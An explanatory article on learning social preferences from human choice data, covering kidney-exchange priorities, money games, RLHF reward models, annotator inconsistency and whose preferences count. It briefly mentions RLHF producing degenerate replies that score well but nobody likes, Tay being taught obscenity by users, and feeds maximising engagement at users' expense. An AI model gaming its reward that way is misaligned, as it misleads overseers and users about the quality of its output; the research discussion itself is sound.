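# Training social decision algorithms on human preference data: whose preferences are learned, and what happens when the system shapes the data

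## How a system learns from people's choices to decide between people

A social decision algorithm is a computer system whose choices determine outcomes for more than one person. These systems rank posts, allocate scarce goods, divide money and advise people in conflict. Some apply rules that a designer or committee wrote. Many learn from preference data, the records of what people chose, rated or ranked in earlier cases. This approach draws on experimental economics, in which researchers use small games with real money to measure how much people care about each other's earnings. It also draws on the statistics of paired comparisons, whose standard model dates from 1952.

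The settings range from the laboratory to ordinary life. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, trained an algorithm on 30 choices that one person had made about dividing money with a stranger, then let it make another choice for the same pair. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used survey answers from 289 people to build a rule for choosing between patients who need a kidney. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. When someone consults a chatbot about a dispute with a neighbour, its advice also affects the neighbour. An affected person is anyone whose outcome such a decision changes, including the neighbour, who has neither used nor trained the chatbot.

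### Decisions without an answer key

Engineers can check a handwriting-recognition program's guesses against the letters the writer meant, but they have no such check for a decision between people. If a 30-year-old who used to drink heavily and a 70-year-old who hardly drank both need the one available kidney, doctors can measure each patient's chances, but no measurement settles who ought to have it. Klockmann and colleagues say machines need to learn social preferences, meaning the weight a person's choices give to other people's outcomes, because these decisions affect several humans and are not true/false questions. Some tasks lack a correct answer even when nobody else's interests are at stake. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and put the results side by side. Readers can prefer one of the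 poems, but neither is correct in the way that the name of a country's president is.

Designers can write the priorities down, as kidney exchanges do. In these exchanges, patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors with one another, and software searches for the best set of swaps because the problem is too large to solve by hand. Committees set the weights that the software gives to different patients, often in an opaque and ad hoc way, according to Freedman and colleagues. The alternative is to ask people to decide particular cases and infer the priorities from their choices. This is practical because most people find it far easier to pick the better of two options than to state a general rule or attach a meaningful number to each option.

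Learning from people's choices also has a weakness, because people often choose badly. Klockmann and colleagues conclude from their experiments that most humans are poor models of ethical conduct, and they favour giving machines explicit ethical rules over adding up what individuals do. In practice, designers combine learned preferences with rules they set themselves. Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should and should not count, and kept the three most popular: age, health behaviour such as drinking, and general health. They also decided in advance, without asking anyone, to maximise the number of transplants and to use the learned priorities only to break ties between equally large sets of swaps.

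### Two games with money

Economists study choices between people using games so simple that a player's choice has few possible explanations. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cared only about money would keep all of it, but most give some away.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but some responders refuse low offers.

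That veto makes a proposer's generosity hard to interpret. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, point out that a selfish proposer may have good reason to make a fair offer even if only a minority of responders would reject an unfair one. Suppose the players have 10 units to divide, every responder accepts an even split, and more than three in eight refuse a split of 8 and 2. Offering the even split earns the proposer 5 for certain, while offering 2 and keeping 8 earns less than 5 on average. A system trained on such offers could therefore misclassify self-interested offers as generous. In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, and Klockmann and colleagues chose that game partly so that they would not have to model what players believed about their partners.

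### From one choice to a number

To learn from a choice, a system needs some way of turning it into a quantity. For decisions that affect two people, economists commonly use a weighted sum:

u = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

Here u, the utility, is how attractive the person finds an outcome, and w is the weight on the other player's payoff. A person with w = 0 is purely selfish, and one with w = 1/2 values both payoffs equally. A person with a negative w would pay to make the other player poorer. Both Klockmann and colleagues and Bruhin and colleagues let w differ depending on whether the person is ahead of or behind the other player, because people who share readily when ahead may resent another's gain when behind.

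Suppose a dictator must choose between (8, 2), keeping 8 and leaving 2, and (5, 5). The utility of (8, 2) is 8(1 − w) + 2w = 8 − 6w, and the utility of (5, 5) is 5 for any w. The dictator prefers the even split when 5 > 8 − 6w, which means w > 1/2. The choice therefore shows whether the dictator's weight on the other person's payoff is above or below 1/2.

One choice gives only a bound, and further choices tighten it. If the dictator who kept 8 would give up (8, 2) for (7, 5), then 7 − 2w must exceed 8 − 6w, so w is between 1/4 and 1/2. These choices don't show how the same person behaves when behind. To learn that, a researcher has to offer a choice such as (4, 4) or (4, 9). A player who chooses (4, 4), when (4, 9) would give the other player more at no cost to the chooser, reveals a negative weight.

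Bruhin and colleagues estimated such weights from long series of binary choices by 174 Swiss university students. The students fell into three groups. Strong altruists, roughly 40 per cent, would pay on average 86 cents to raise the other player's payoff by a dollar when ahead, and 19 cents when behind. Moderate altruists, roughly half, would pay 15 cents and 7 cents. The remaining tenth put a large negative weight on the other's payoff when behind and otherwise behaved selfishly. In the formula, a person with weight w will pay w/(1 − w) dollars to raise the other's payoff by one dollar, so 86 cents corresponds to a weight of about 0.46 and 15 cents to about 0.13. On these averages, even a strong altruist would keep the 8 in the example above, though only just, and would accept (7, 5).

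No purely selfish group emerged among the students, which fits the conclusion of Fehr and Charness's (2025) review, *Social Preferences*, that purely self-interested people are a minority. The finding about the mix of types is less secure. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in the German Internet Panel (Kerschbamer and Muller, 2017), in which about two-thirds disliked inequality whether it favored them or others. That type did not appear among the students, so an algorithm trained on them would learn to divide money differently from one trained on the panel.

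### From many choices to a score

A strong altruist with w = 0.46 gets a utility of 5.24 from (8, 2) and 5 from (5, 5). These utilities are so close that the same person might well choose differently on another day. Statistical models allow for this by predicting the probability of each choice. They multiply the difference d between the two utilities by a number k that expresses how consistently the person chooses, then convert the result into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−kd)). With k = 1, the strong altruist picks (8, 2) about 56 per cent of the time. A moderate altruist, for whom d is 2.22, picks it about 90 per cent of the time.

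The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, applies this idea to options that have no stated payoffs. Each option gets a score, and the probability that someone prefers X to Y is the logistic function of X's score minus Y's score. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this is the binary logit model economists already use to study choice. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

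Freedman and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three imaginary patients, a, b and c, and 100 survey answers about each pair. Respondents pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting strengths, whose logarithms are the scores, are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. The predicted chance that a is picked over b is then 1.00/(1.00 + 0.57), or about 64 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a over c and 59 per cent for b over c. Doubling all three strengths would change no prediction, because only their ratios matter. That leaves two free numbers to fit three proportions, which is why the predictions differ slightly from the survey results.

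In the survey, the researchers described eight kinds of patient by combining two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of health. Each of the 289 respondents judged all 28 pairs, which gave 8,092 comparisons. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank received a strength of 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission received 0.24, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission received 0.003. Freedman and colleagues explain that the gap between the first two shows how rarely respondents would choose against the first patient, so it does not mean that saving the first patient matters four times as much as saving the second. When they replaced the strengths with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, their simulated exchange matched almost the same patients. The order itself had a large effect. Each kind of patient found a match about 62 per cent of the time without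 priorities, but with them the top-ranked kind found one nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind.

A probability of 63 per cent can describe one person who wavers or a hundred people who disagree, and the Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish between them. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up to the kidney study, points out that fitting a single set of scores to everyone's pooled answers makes the algorithm favour the same kind of patient every time, even if many respondents chose the other.

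### Training a chatbot on comparisons

Eight patient profiles fit in a short table, but the possible replies of a chatbot do not. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict a score for any reply, including replies that no person has judged. Training a system against such a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that can already follow a user's question, and it has three steps:

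1. Annotators, people whom a developer pays or asks to judge outputs, compare two or more replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. Engineers fit the reward model to these comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that preferred replies score higher than rejected ones.
3. The language model produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

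Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds a step after the comparisons. When several annotators have judged the same reply, the developer must combine their verdicts, for instance by majority rule. In the last step, developers maximise the average score minus a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. They need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement and becomes unreliable on replies unlike those it was fitted to. Without it, training tends to find degenerate replies that nobody likes but that still score well.

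Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a neighbour about noise. One reply takes the user's side, and another suggests that the neighbour may have a point. An annotator's choice between them shifts the reward model's scores and the chatbot's later advice in other people's quarrels. The choice shows only that one reply seemed better to the annotator than the other. As Lambert notes, the chosen reply need not be correct, and sometimes every option is wrong.

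RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. When a program can check the answer to a task, developers reward the model for answering correctly. Some developers train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and some have another language model supply part of the judgements. Human comparisons remain important for tasks with no answer key, such as giving advice about other people.

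### The circle

The system learns from people's choices, then makes decisions that affect those people's lives. Those decisions help to create the circumstances in which people later choose again, and their new choices become the next round of training data.

Klockmann and colleagues give policing as an example of such a feedback loop. Software sends officers to districts with high recorded crime; if the officers patrol nowhere else, new records come mostly from those districts, and the software sends officers there again. The simulated kidney exchange contains a milder version, because the patients whom the algorithm matches on one day affect who is left waiting on the next. Chatbot users are part of a similar loop, because many applications ask them to rate a reply or choose between two, and the replies come from the company's own models. People's preferences may also change in the meantime.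 Lambert observes that the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward for a given action in a given situation, whereas human preferences change constantly with experience.

The circle raises the questions of who supplies the choices and whether the system has influenced them. Freedman and colleagues recruited their respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They warn that these workers may not represent the general population, and that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons. For chatbots, Coyne describes three roles that an annotator's judgement may have. It may stand in for the developer's own view, serve as evidence about some fact, or carry authority because the annotators represent the public. A person who has lived with a system's earlier decisions, and who picks from options that the system produced,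 is no longer an independent source of instruction for it.

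## What a recorded choice says about a person's values

Even a choice that no system has influenced can be hard to interpret, because different motives can produce the same record in the data. In the earlier example, an annotator compares two replies about a quarrel between neighbours and picks the one that takes the user's side. The annotator may have argued with a neighbour that morning and would pick the other reply tomorrow. They may consistently prefer supportive advice. They may believe that an adviser ought to support whoever asks, even though they personally like blunter answers. Or they may have no opinion and click because the task requires an answer.

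A recorded choice, such as a click, can express a passing choice, a stable preference, a moral judgement or nothing at all. A stable preference helps predict what the same person will choose next month, while a passing choice does not. A moral judgement concerns what anyone should do, and it may conflict with the person's own conduct. For example, a player who keeps 8 of 10 units in the dictator game may still think that sharing is right. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, similarly distinguishes what users do, what they prefer and what they value, and warns that treating these as interchangeable risks mistaking engagement for welfare.

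### The revealed-preference argument

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose. For training data, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People know what they want.
2. They choose accordingly.
3. The recorded options are the ones they had in mind.
4. Their recorded choices therefore show what they want.

For many tasks, the premises are close enough to true. Most people can tell a clear reply from a garbled one and will pick the clear one whenever asked. The premises are less reliable when a choice is unfamiliar or requires weighing one person's claims against another's, even if annotators answer sincerely and don't try to steer the system.

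### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have doubted for sixty years that people always know what they want. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave answers that had little relation to each other. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the respondent has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case, in which people construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people make different choices about the same medical treatment depending on whether a doctor describes it as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate.

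Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They place annotators' responses on a spectrum by how much information they contain about the annotators' values. Non-attitudes contain none, and Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences contain some, but it may not carry over to another wording or another day. Genuine preferences contain the most and are the right data for training. A separate category, measurement artefacts, covers failures of the task itself, such as when an annotator has not read the reply.

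Ghafouri and colleagues locate a response on this spectrum by testing whether the annotator is consistent. A researcher can show the same item again later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask about the same value through a different item. Most preference datasets do not allow such tests, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that do: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100.

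The researchers searched for pairs of similar items that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. About 20 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning and an annotator could reasonably rate them differently. On the other three, which the researchers judged equivalent, 17 per cent of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

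In PRISM the researchers also examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given clearly different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

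These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that most PRISM ratings are empty. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of which content could give someone a reason for a preference. They inferred the annotators' states of mind from the scores and the content.

### Who remains after filtering

Removing inconsistent annotators changed the results in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority changed its verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A chatbot that refuses whatever the majority calls harmful would therefore respond differently to nearly one prompt in five after the filtering.

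Pooling everyone's answers cancels out individual errors if they scatter evenly around the right value. This is the usual defence of pooling, but here the inconsistent annotators leaned towards leniency. There are at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for filtering.

Some of these annotators may have had no opinion. A person who picks numbers at random between 0 and 100 will average about 50. If attentive annotators average 75, random answers lower the overall average without reflecting a lenient view, so a developer can drop them without excluding anyone's opinion.

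But the consistency test may also favour a particular way of judging. Someone who rates every prompt about a dangerous subject at 95 can never show a 15-point gap, while someone who thinks the harm depends on who is asking, and why, will spread their ratings widely and is more likely to fail. Dropping the second person removes a view about harm from the data. The correlation of −0.65 that Ghafouri and colleagues report between inconsistency and harm ratings fits both explanations.

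Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter does not seem to exclude a recognisable social group. It may still exclude people who share an outlook, and a developer who filters without checking for this is choosing whose views count. One way to check is to show annotators their conflicting ratings and ask them to explain, since an annotator who has a reason for the difference is expressing an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

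### The same kidney question, twenty times

Unstable preferences about greetings may not be surprising, because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. Choosing between two patients is far weightier. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's answers to such questions stay the same over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they recruited 82 people online and asked them in each of ten sessions to judge 60 pairs of fictional patients, choosing which patient should get the only available kidney. The study therefore measured moral judgement, not what participants would do for a patient they knew. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts about them in shuffled order. The analysis covered the 52 people who gave at least half of the answers.

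In the larger study, of 52 people, participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time on the three repeated pairs designed to be easy, and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the three contested pairs. Only five people never changed an answer to any of the six pairs. The smaller study, with 19 people in the analysis, had one pair that divided participants about as much as the contested pairs did, and they departed from their usual answer to it about 10 per cent of the time.

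One contested pair compared a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant with one who would gain 20 years but was obese and had waited less time. Pooled answers split 53 to 47. When asked repeatedly, individuals gave their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, whereas someone tossing a coin 20 times would get the more frequent side about 59 per cent of the time on average. Most of the split therefore came from disagreement between people rather than from individuals changing their answers. Even so, the figures imply that a person asked twice would give different answers about one time in five.

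Carelessness does not explain the changes well, because participants took longer on this pair when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds). Answers were least stable when a participant's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. This is a practical problem because close calls are the most informative questions for a system learning where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

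Boerstler and colleagues offer another interpretation of the close calls, in which a participant who is indifferent between two patients may pick one today and the other tomorrow without any change in values. The choice still matters to the patients, and a system that treats an arbitrary answer as a firm priority will give one of them a kidney for no reason the participant would recognise.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed 80 per cent of the time, and models of different people agreed 73 per cent of the time. Sixty answers are too few to pin down a person's rule, so the small difference between these figures does not show that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers. When the researchers simulated participants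 who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the session models agreed only 89 per cent of the time. The gap between 80 and 89 per cent is better evidence that the way people decided shifted between sessions.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and apparent priorities were both unstable than for the 147 who were stable in both. For the unstable group, errors also tended to increase as more questions came between the training and the test.

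Some of the change may be moral learning. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, perhaps because they were working out what mattered to them or because they were tired. A system should follow the later answers if they were learning, but the earlier answers are better evidence if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle this because they contain no reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, an interview study from 2025, shows what reasons can add by describing two interviewees who, when asked to explain, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count.

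These participants were all members of the public judging invented patients. Doctors, or people waiting for a kidney themselves, might choose more consistently or be inconsistent in different ways.

### The options people had in mind

A kidney survey records only a few attributes for each of two patients, but the respondent may have pictured more. Four people in the interview study wanted further information about the patients and said it could change their decision. A respondent who imagines the missing details differently on two occasions is choosing between different patients each time, although the record shows the same pair.

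Wording can have a similar effect. One PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same annotator gave a rating of zero to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the two requests as equivalent and the ratings as a constructed preference, but the annotator may have read the first request as sabotage and the second as engineering.

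Asking an annotator the same question again does not reveal every misunderstanding. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can give consistent answers to a different question. A developer who mistakes their disagreement for a clash of values might build a separate chatbot for each of them when a clearer instruction would have been enough.

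### Choosing what one does not want

People can also know what they want, understand the options and still choose something else. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps almost without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach.

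Their mathematical model of an online feed divides the user into an impulsive part and a forward-looking part. Each item is worth v on average to the forward-looking part, for as long as it remains interested, and costs W, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item there is a probability q that the interest continues. Once it ends, the user tries to leave, but with probability p the last item triggers an impulse to look at another, and the same can happen after every further item. For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

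session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items that came after. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Items the user wanted | Pull of each item (p) | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
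| 5 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A user who views ten items in a session may have gained a great deal or no more than by staying away. A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish the last two rows. If it keeps making its content more compulsive, sessions will lengthen until the user's net benefit falls below zero and the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform changes only p, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

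The platform in this model fails even though it aims to make its users happy, because it assumes that people choose what they want. Content in the model can also become more compelling and more valuable together, and longer sessions are then a good sign up to a point. The model is theoretical and does not measure how often real feeds resemble the fourth row or the fifth. Lerman argues that the bias is systematic because fast emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system that learns from clicks will learn mostly from the reactions.

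### Goals and mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking part's preferences as the user's real ones. That seems reasonable for crisps, but no record of eating could have established it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty is general. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet, meaning that she matches it and they compare cards. Two descriptions fit what she did:

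- Alice wants to win the money, and correctly judges that her hand is probably better.
- Alice wants Bob to win the money, and wrongly judges that his hand is probably better.

The same choice can be explained by opposite goals if one explanation also assumes that the person made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann model behaviour as the product of a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any errors. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observations don't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

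When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails for explanations of a person's choices. About the simplest explanation of Alice's choices is that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes mistakes. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is almost as simple, in which she has the opposite goals and systematically acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these absurd explanations are simple, given a reasonable measure of simplicity, but they argue only informally that the sensible one is more complicated.

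The standard logistic choice model also cannot distinguish someone who usually picks what they prefer from someone with the opposite preferences who usually picks what they like less. It predicts choices from k × d, where k is the person's consistency and d is the difference in utility between the options. If both change sign, their product stays the same, and so does every prediction. Modellers exclude the second person by requiring k to be positive. This assumes that people choose what they prefer more often than not, which no amount of choice data can confirm.

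Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, which suggests they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. With a few such assumptions, further evidence becomes useful. If Alice also calls when she can see that Bob's cards are worse, it is more plausible that she wants the money, provided her goals have not changed and she can read the cards. Other researchers have modeled specific errors, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimated people's goals and errors together.

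Evidence beyond recorded choices also helps. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms combine records of behaviour with other data, even in small amounts. Lerman recommends surveys of users' considered preferences and direct measures of their wellbeing, and Keswani and colleagues want people to give reasons along with their choices. These methods still require assumptions, because a survey answer is itself behaviour and people can be wrong about themselves. But assuming that people usually describe their wishes correctly when they have time to think is easier to defend than assuming that they want whatever they click on.

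## Who supplies the choices, and who ought to

A developer who could interpret every recorded choice correctly would still have to decide whose choices to record. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) treats this as a question of standing, which comes before measurement and aggregation. A person has standing if the system counts their preferences in what it learns. Measurement is how a designer finds out what each person values, and non-attitudes, impulses and mistakes are measurement problems. Aggregation combines many people's values into one decision rule.

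The term "standing" comes from law, where people need a sufficient connection to a case before they may take part in it. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. Driving fast suits them, but driving more slowly saves energy, which benefits almost everyone else. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed. The occupants have standing, but the people who live with the pollution do not. Engineers can exclude them without deciding to, by collecting data where it is easiest to collect, inside the car.

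Baum argues that a system cannot work out for itself who should have standing, meaning whose preferences count, because any process for settling that question must start with somebody's answers. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers must therefore make the first decision about standing. A designer who writes the rules without consulting the public also makes that decision, by giving standing to one person.

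### How people get into the data

Users supply preference data by using a product and rating its outputs, so people who use a chatbot heavily and like rating things supply more of the data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they quickly taught it to be obscene. As Baum puts it, the design gave those users standing, and Microsoft afterwards struggled with how to give it to a more suitable mix of people.

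Developers recruit annotators and can control who they are, but the group is small. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that a few thousand annotators may supply the preferences for a model that serves billions of people. Annotation is also expensive, and Coyne attributes the shortage of representative datasets partly to this cost and partly to developers' reliance on crowdworkers. The PRISM dataset was one attempt to recruit a broader group.

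The neighbour in the quarrel contributes to the data only if they also happen to be a user or an annotator, or if a developer seeks out people in the neighbour's position. Similarly, a patient waiting for a kidney could have influenced the simulated kidney exchange only if they happened to take the survey on Mechanical Turk.

Other affected people cannot answer at all. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and Baum notes that excluding children could tilt a system's values, for example because young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Parents care about their children's success, which limits the damage. People who are not yet born have weaker protection, since most studies find that people value distant events less than present ones. The usual remedy is a proxy who answers for them, but the designer then has to choose the proxy and decide how much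 those answers count. Designers also cannot yet ask present users' later selves what they prefer.

Animals raise the same difficulty. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum warns that robots which learn only from people could continue the mistreatment of animals on factory farms. They could make it worse if the outlook of farm managers replaced the sympathy of farmhands. An animal's behaviour gives some information about what it wants, but a designer has to make large assumptions to interpret it.

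Developers are the easiest group to overlook because their preferences enter the data without appearing as records. They choose the questions, write the instructions and decide which annotators to keep. If the instructions ask which reply best fits company policy, the data will mainly reflect that policy, even if ten thousand annotators answer sincerely. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) shows how a designer could deliberately bias the results by giving standing only to allies or by asking loaded questions. He compares this to election rules that make voting easier for some citizens than for others. Most skewed samples probably have more ordinary causes, such as cost and convenience, but the people left out are equally unrepresented.

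### Why an annotator's judgement should count

Whether a sample is good depends on what the developer wants from it. Coyne distinguishes three reasons an annotator's judgement might count, and they require different people.

On the first ground, which Coyne calls extension, annotators answer as the developer would if it had time to judge every case, so the right annotators are people who predict the developer's views well. The developer has no reason to keep an answer it disagrees with, because its own view was the target. OpenAI's researchers did this when they trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in 2022, and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and used 75 per cent agreement with their own answers as a flexible cut-off when recruiting.

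On the second ground, annotators supply evidence. To find out whether a chatbot has recommended a safe dose of a medicine, the developer should ask people who know about medicines, and should reconsider its own view when theirs differs. Asking more people also helps. If 101 annotators each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, fails if the annotators tend to make the same mistake.

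Annotators can also supply evidence about what a community thinks. Coyne's example is whether it is offensive for a chatbot to repeat offensive words from a popular song. There may be no fact about this beyond what people find offensive, so a developer needs a sample that resembles the community. If 60 of 100 people say yes, the developer has learned how opinion is divided, and recording only the majority's answer would lose that information.

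The third ground is authority, meaning that the annotators have a right to decide. It suits questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles them. Coyne also applies it to whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The election has a factual result, but a policy of refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A single annotator has no such right, but Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to follow their decisions. The group then works like a small legislature, and the developer has a reason to comply even when the group seems wrong.

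| Ground | Whom to ask | A suitable question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer does | Which reply best fits company policy? | Error about the developer's view |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Error about the fact |
| Evidence of a community's view | A sample that resembles the community | Would most people here find this offensive? | Information about the community |
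| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | A dispute that needs a fair procedure |

The grounds also give different reasons for wanting a varied group. A developer estimating a community's view needs each section of the public represented in proportion to its size. A developer looking for harms needs variety more than proportion, since members of a small group may recognise a harm to themselves that everyone else misses. Coyne observes that under extension, complaints about an unrepresentative sample miss the point, and one would expect the annotators to resemble the developers.

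Developers often combine the grounds in ways that undermine them. If they select people to represent the public and then remove those who disagree with the company, the group loses the independence that gave it authority. Some combinations are coherent. A jury's verdict, for example, has force both because juries are fairly good at finding the truth and because their members are chosen at random from the public. Coyne finds milder conflicts in well-known projects. When Anthropic's researchers trained a chatbot in 2022, they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't screen them for agreement, which fits the evidence ground. But they also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, through which their own views could reach the workers.

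Unclear instructions cause a related problem. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that replies were helpful, truthful and harmless, but they could reasonably wonder whether to judge harmlessness by OpenAI's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, and recommends separate training procedures for separate qualities, each with its own annotators and instructions. The developer would still have to decide how much each quality matters, and which of the three grounds to base that decision on.

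For decisions between people, the authority ground has a gap. In a representative sample of the public, the neighbour in the quarrel has no more say than anyone else, and a representative sample of a country will include few people who need a kidney. Coyne mentions giving small groups more influence than their numbers would bring, but means demographic minorities. People with a lot at stake in a particular decision have a different claim, closer to legal standing, and random selection does not account for it.

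### Whom developers have asked

In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, which reports the results of a public consultation on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

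Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranking four replies to each prompt and giving reasons. OpenAI's researchers had chosen the prompts and generated the replies, three of the four for each prompt to cover a realistic range of opinion. According to OpenAI, participants also scored six ready-made criteria that a good reply might meet, from −10 to 10, and could add their own, but nobody else saw or rated the additions. Only OpenAI's criteria could therefore be rated by more than one participant.

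To compare the public's views with the Model Spec, the researchers had the model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies by applying the document. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the agreement may have come from the model's earlier training on human preference data and not from the Model Spec, so the 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the document than it seems.

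OpenAI changed the document after the consultation, adopting some proposals, deferring others and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change the rules at the top of the document's hierarchy, which users cannot override. During the review, staff considered dangers that the participants had not necessarily weighed, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. Participants had ranked replies to one prompt at a time, without considering how other people would be affected if the chatbot gave the same kind of reply to millions. The researchers did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views accurately.

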